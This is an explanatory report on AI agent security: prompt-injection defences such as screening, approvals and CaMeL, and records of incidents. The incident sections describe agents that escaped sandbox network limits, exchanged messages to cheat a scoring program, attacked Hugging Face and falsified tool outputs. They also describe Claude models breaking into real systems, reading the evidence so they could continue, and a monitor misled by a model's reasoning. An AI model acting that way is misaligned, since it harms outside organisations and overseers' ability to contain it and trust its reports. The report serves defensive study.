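Screening adds a second program to detect attacks or dangerous actions. Anthropic inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and in Claude Code another classifier can block dangerous tool calls. *StepGuard* describes a guard model that also checks tool calls before they run, and its tests measure completed tasks as well as successful attacks. In tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, safeguards cut the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

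Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both of its layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the layers' mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get through. But the mistakes may well be related, since both layers are models that learned from examples. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers prepared separately for the main model and its guard, then defeated both together.

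False alarms are the main drawback of screening, and they are more likely on tasks with more tool results. If a screener wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless tool results, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task with 50 harmless results is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Some agents would recover by finding another source, but others would fail the task.

### Asking the user

A person who approves each important action can stop an attack that has worked on the model. The main drawback is the time and attention this takes. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and each approval takes ten seconds, the approvals take 50 minutes, and most people would stop reading the requests long before the end.

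Users may also not understand what they are approving, and developers can misjudge when to ask. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it exempted one that looked harmless. Researchers showed that an attack could use that command to leak private keys. Claude Code now uses automatic screening by default, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect people to check every step.

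Asking a person for approval works better for a few actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier. The request should show the actual recipient and amount, because a compromised agent could describe the payment misleadingly.

### CaMeL and related designs

Other designs accept that planted text may fool a model, and try to stop that text from choosing the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, from 2025. Suppose the user asks for the solar figures from a web page and wants the chart sent to a colleague, Maria. CaMeL handles the task like this:

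1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the page, extract the figures, draw the chart, look up Maria's address and send the chart.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the figures.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data's origin against a policy. It might refuse, for example, to send a private file to an address that came from a web page.

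In CaMeL, the first model finishes writing the program before anyone opens the page, so text on the page can't add a step to it. The text can still supply false figures, because CaMeL doesn't check whether what the agent reads is true.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to an ordinary sandbox. If the sandbox allows email, planted text could still get the agent to send secrets in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents and the address came from. But CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

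In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It lost about one in 12 of the tasks that the agent could otherwise have done. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that handles money, though perhaps not for one that plans holidays. The loss is probably greater for open-ended work. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a website, the agent can't write the whole program before reading the guide.

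Tracking the origin of data also becomes harder once a model mixes its sources. If a model reads a private contract and a public web page together, the system has to assume that everything the model writes is both private and untrusted. After a few steps, almost all the data is treated this way, and a strict policy would block almost everything. Later designs allow controlled exceptions, such as letting a person approve one untrusted document for one purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work on planning around untrusted data so that the user gets fewer approval requests.

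### Stricter systems or better models

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate monitor would check every action against an explicit policy, and the agent would have only the permissions its task needs. People can inspect and test such a policy. If the monitor works correctly, tightening the policy never reopens a security hole that an earlier version closed, whereas retraining a model might.

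As evidence, the paper analyses eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. By its count, all eleven let information flow somewhere it shouldn't have, and six involved excessive permissions. The analysis is persuasive about what went wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the proposed remedies would work in practice. The researchers chose the cases, judged in hindsight which principle would have helped, and didn't rebuild the products to repeat the attacks.

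They also acknowledge the largest gap in their proposal, which is that someone has to turn an ordinary request into exact rules. A program can do little with "Don't share anything sensitive" unless the rules specify what is sensitive, which changes from task to task. If a language model writes the rules, its mistakes become part of the policy.

One argument for relying on better models is that a good model can use context that no policy includes and adapt when a task changes halfway through. It may also detect a figure on a page that looks wrong, which a system that only controls actions can't do. Strict systems take engineering work and block some legitimate tasks, while attack success rates on the best models have fallen quickly without such systems.

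However, a low rate is not a guarantee. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A few months earlier, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier saying that no existing agent was secure against these attacks. Models have improved a lot since then, but his statement is still true if "secure" means that attacks cannot succeed.

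The two approaches work well together, and the right balance depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A resistant model is probably enough for an agent that charts public statistics. An agent that can move a company's money will attract persistent attackers, so its limits shouldn't depend entirely on the model's judgement.

### What the tests miss

Real attackers study the defence they face and adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attacks adapted to a particular defence got past systems with a reported attack success rate of zero. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants had apparently not run out of ideas when it ended. A fixed benchmark can't measure this adaptation, and a model's score on one may get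 worse after release as people learn the model's weaknesses.

The test environments are also much simpler than a real account. Many of the competition's tool results were prepared in advance or written by another model, and the attacker could plant text in only one place. The agent took a single turn, although it could call several tools in that turn. A real assistant may have years of email, several connected services and a memory that persists between tasks. It may also work for weeks, which would give an attacker time to return more than once.

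In other ways, the competition made attacks easier than they are in practice. Participants could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while most real attackers would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. Nobody knows how much these differences offset each other, so a test rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of hostile web pages will succeed.

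Most published rates also count every successful attack equally, whether the agent marks one email as read or sends out a customer database. A company that wants to know its own risk would have to repeat the test with its own permissions and data, and decide which failures it could accept.

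## Incidents and records of agents in use

Security tests imitate an outside attacker, but nobody attacked the agents in the best-documented sandbox failure of 2026. In July, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws, agents got past their network limits and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site. OpenAI published a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August.

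### A closed machine with a shared service

OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, so it relied on the sandbox to contain them. According to the technical report, each run had its own container with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set the network rules separately, and they varied by task. It intended some containers to have no internet access or tools. Others could install packages from an internal mirror or read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

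The design was sensible in outline, but the mirror had to reach the internet to fetch packages. The container had no direct internet access, but it could reach the mirror, so a flaw in the mirror could let an agent reach the internet.

Agents reached an outside website on 8 July, a day before the test's first confirmed case of an agent taking control of the virtual machine around its container. A stronger barrier between the container and its host would not have prevented that access.

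The mirror also weakened the separation between agents. OpenAI meant them to work independently, but they could all reach the same service and used it to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

The tasks made matters worse, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and some may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents seldom gave up, and those that used more reasoning were more likely to join in. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which would at least give them an alternative to looking for a workaround.

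### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
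| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the package service fail | Staff rebuilt the service and tightened access, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The last alert came 11 days after agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were involved.

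Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sharply criticizes this response in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He points out that no one acted on the May sighting and that staff rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

The June alert is perhaps the most worrying part of the timeline, because the monitoring worked and staff traced the activity to the right test, but they let it continue. Better detection would not have helped much unless someone also had the authority and a clear reason to stop the run.

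### What OpenAI changed

The main changes correspond fairly closely to the faults:

| Fault | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Agents took control of the virtual machine around their containers | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with restricted access to the host |
| Agents found a way around the outbound network controls | Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster |
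| A shared service provided a route to the internet | OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace services that sandboxes can reach |
| Staff missed early signs or let the tests continue | Wider monitoring, alerts at any hour, and tools to stop whole groups of tests quickly |

The virtual machines address the first fault. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI chose microVMs for its sandboxes because a kernel flaw could defeat a container, and a chain of flaws could defeat gVisor. This argument has grown stronger as agents have become better at combining flaws.

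The two network layers limit what an agent can reach even if it takes over its sandbox. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls should prevent a compromised service from changing those rules. High-risk work can no longer have any route to the internet, direct or indirect, except through a cached service when the task needs it.

Two network layers would add little protection if both allowed traffic to the same flawed service. OpenAI therefore also has to harden the package service and anything else the sandbox can reach. This is probably the most important change, since it deals with the route the agents used.

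OpenAI now uses a model to monitor other models' written reasoning and actions during training and tests. It had such monitors before July, but not on this test. The most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI made this rule in direct response to what happened in June.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A better test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen.

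When OpenAI announced the changes, it was still developing the tools for stopping tests across the company, and some research could not resume until its systems had been upgraded. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. These are substantial delays for a company competing to release better models.

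Green mentions that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot. The new limits had evidently not blocked every route to outside systems, though this time OpenAI caught the agent.

### How much outsiders have checked

Both August documents give OpenAI's own account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings, but OpenAI chose what to publish.

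*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them for it. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared messages to help each other cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5%.

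The investigators largely support OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to score well on the test. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

In more than 7% of the records, agents had deliberately made a tool's output look different from what it was. The examples were easy to notice, and the investigators saw no agent successfully change the original log for that period. This supports keeping the session log outside the sandbox, where agents can't edit it. The altered outputs also suggest that reviewers should compare the log with other evidence, such as network records, because a log can accurately record an output that an agent has falsified.

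The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the planned remedies were adequate. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' behavior much more closely than the new sandbox.

### Anthropic's incidents and the Binance theft

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. These six runs made up three separate incidents.

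A fourth incident was discovered in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of work. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

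| Model | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It gained access to a company's database, including several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Harmful software that it published ran on 15 real systems, and it gained access to a security company's systems |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | It broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |
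| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task |

In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the internet open. Claude did not have to break out of its sandbox, whereas OpenAI's sandbox failed because agents found flaws in it. Nobody had checked that Anthropic's network was closed. Trying to reach the internet from each sandbox before starting the test might have caught the mistake.

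None of Anthropic's runs involved cooperation between agents, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. But detection was also slow. The earliest of the first three incidents took place in April, and the fourth in January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, since Claude appeared to believe that everything it reached was part of an exercise. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks that Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about the possible harm.

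Outside organisations have checked little of this so far. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. This access is broader than METR had in the OpenAI investigation.

By contrast, people directed the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. The next day, Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all customer losses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools while gaining control of two more developers' systems. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted.

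It is unclear how much the AI tool mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that every other part of the attack used familiar methods and needed no AI. He thinks the new element was that the victim had an AI tool the attackers could use. If so, the main question for other companies is what someone with a stolen account could do with their AI tools. A sandbox wouldn't help if the tool inside it has permission to change important systems.

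Segal recommends virtual machines for people rather than agents. Running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine keeps it away from an employee's work computer. This precaution would have guarded against one of the earlier break-ins at Binance, in which an engineer ran a malicious coding test during a fake job interview.

### Is a virtual machine enough?

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for security work, escaped from an ordinary virtual machine in an August 2026 test. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that virtual machines won't contain such agents, writing "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026). iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* draws a similar conclusion about containers.

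Trail of Bits recommends using smaller virtual machines rather than giving them up. When the same model ran in Firecracker, it crashed the host but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time. This somewhat supports the decision to keep Firecracker small.

Smaller virtual machines can also do less. Trail of Bits warns that even a display adds code that an agent could attack, but an agent that tests a website by clicking through it needs a display. A company could give such agents a full virtual machine and keep sensitive data and connections away from it.

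Trail of Bits also wants faster updates. Its tester had used an older version of Linux, chosen for stability, and found that it lacked some fixes that were already public. A competent agent can look for this kind of gap. The unpatched kernel that Green mentions suggests that large companies have the problem too.

Updates cannot fix flaws that nobody has found, and both the OpenAI incident and the Trail of Bits test involved unknown flaws. An operator has good reason to use a smaller machine as well as faster updates, because a smaller machine should have fewer flaws and faster updates shorten the time in which a known flaw can be exploited.

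This evidence doesn't necessarily mean that virtual machines are obsolete. Agents escape through particular mistakes in the software or its configuration, and defenders can use the same models to find those mistakes, as OpenAI plans to do with its sandboxes. This defence depends on finding and fixing flaws faster than agents find new ones, and a few incidents can't show whether defenders will manage that. The earlier test is limited evidence about other machines, because it involved one tester and one computer with some hardware protections switched off.

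### Layered limits

Layered limits are meant to protect against the failure of any single barrier. An agent that escapes its virtual machine should still have no useful credentials and no open route to the internet, and its activity should set off an alert. Trail of Bits also suggests limiting how long an agent can run and starting each run in a new environment.

CoSAI, a coalition that works on AI security, distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, an agent is allowed to call a gym's booking service, but nothing restricts whose reservations it can act on, so it can change a stranger's booking without leaving its sandbox. A better rule would allow it to change only its user's reservations.

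Each layer also needs maintenance, and people may mistake several layers for independent protections. In the OpenAI incident, a flaw in the package service could defeat the network rules, although the container, the network rules and the package service looked like separate defences. OpenAI also warns that unrelated changes can open a gap in a system that was safe when staff first checked it. Layers therefore need repeated testing, which small companies may struggle to afford.

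### Relying on the model

Anthropic argues that secure machines will never be enough and that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. A model with good judgement would stop when it realised it was in a stranger's database, even if the network allowed it to continue. Anthropic's unreleased research model did stop, as did some agents in OpenAI's test. A few of those agents recognised from the shared messages that others were attacking real systems and refused to take part.

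Models also seem to be improving. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published harmful software, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that they thought the situation was simulated, which it was, so these figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

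OpenAI reports a much larger effect from the instructions and harness around the model. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the July test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT customers use. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but OpenAI created the test itself after the incident and built it around behaviour it already knew about.

The main objection to relying on the model is that a 30% rate is unacceptable for an action this serious, and even 1% might be. Good conduct can also be partly luck. When Anthropic reran its research model from earlier points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack instead of stopping. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning of behaviour this severe. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor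 to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The damage a failure could cause also grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Roughly:

expected damage = probability of failure × damage per failure

Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine because it makes the company's developers more productive. The gain may be worth the risk for Anthropic, but a better-behaved model doesn't automatically make the system safer. If better training makes failures ten times rarer but wider access makes each one 100 times more damaging, expected damage rises tenfold.

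In the OpenAI incident, instructions from one agent changed the behaviour of others in separate sandboxes, a problem that neither stronger virtual machines nor network limits fully solve. In a passage of Green's essay quoted by Willison (2026), Green asks readers to imagine personal assistants in place of the test agents and email or shared documents in place of the package service. A harmful instruction could then spread from one assistant to the next even if every sandbox were sound. Green had not seen this happen outside experiments.

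A company can stop agents from sending each other messages through a package service, but it can't do the same with email if the assistant's job is to read and send email. The company would have to rely partly on the model's resistance to prompt injection and partly on limits, such as requiring the assistant to ask the user before forwarding anything to many people.

For most work, a microVM with few permissions and a tightly restricted network still seems sound. An agent that charts solar statistics has little reason to attack its sandbox, which holds nothing valuable. A model with strong security skills and no safeguards needs much stronger containment, especially if its task may be impossible.

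### What developers and users disclose

Incidents don't show how people ordinarily set up and use agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, provides some evidence about developers. It covers 45 types of information about each of 30 agents, and found documented isolation for only nine of them. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

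These figures measure what companies disclosed, and even a documented sandbox may have a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package service. The sample was also deliberately selected from well-known products, so nine out of 30 is not an estimate of the share of all agents that run in a sandbox. Still, customers need this information to compare products before buying, and most of the companies had not published it.

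Censuses of MCP tools show which tools agents could connect to. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or an email account. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Over that period, tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use.

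That rise matters for security, but the census estimated use from downloads, and one download may lead to thousands of calls or none. It also left out the private tools that companies build for their own systems, which may include many of the riskiest ones. And a tool that edits files could be changing a disposable copy in a sandbox or a company's only copy of its accounts.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and its developer service to see what users allow agents to do. New Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

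One explanation is that people stop approving each action as they gain experience and instead watch for signs of trouble. This makes sense for a programmer who can undo a bad edit. It works less well when an agent does harm in a single step, since the user may notice only afterwards. Another possible explanation is that people who dislike giving Claude freedom may use it less and never become experienced users.

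In the developer service, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these judgements from limited information, because Anthropic can't always see what a customer's system does with a tool call. Even at 0.8%, a million tool calls would still include about 8,000 irreversible ones, not all of them trivial.

All these records are from early 2026 or before. The index covers products, the census covers available tools, and Anthropic's data covers one company's customers, so the records can't be combined to estimate, for example, how many people give an unsandboxed agent access to their email.

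### Why incidents do not give a rate

To calculate how often agents cause serious harm, one needs two numbers:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ number of sessions in which one could have happened

Incident reports usually lack the figures needed to work out how often such incidents happen. The Binance theft shows that attackers can use a company's AI tool, but nobody has published how many companies have similar tools or how many attackers have tried to use them.

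Anthropic reported how many records it searched, which is unusual, but its searches produced very different rates. The six runs from July were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed. The seven runs known by September were about one in 69 million of the records in the wider search. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many records of other kinds of work. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, who use Claude with more safeguards and seldom ask it to attack a computer.

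It is also unclear how to count failures. Four of Anthropic's runs attacked the same company during the same test, so they could count as four failures or one. The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI case influenced each other, so counting them as 1,200 independent failures would be misleading.

The number of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four it now knows about, and the organisations it had reached in July had noticed nothing. If companies search more carefully, the number of reported incidents could rise even as agents become safer. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That is reassuring, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the rate without the number of runs and some idea of what the scan could miss.

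METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of agents' misbehaviour. To give a useful rate of incidents, companies would also have to publish how many sessions they searched, what the agents could access, and how they looked for incidents. They could test the search by adding known examples of misbehaviour to the records. If the search found 80 of 100 added examples, a count of eight real incidents would suggest about ten in total, assuming the real ones were no harder to find.
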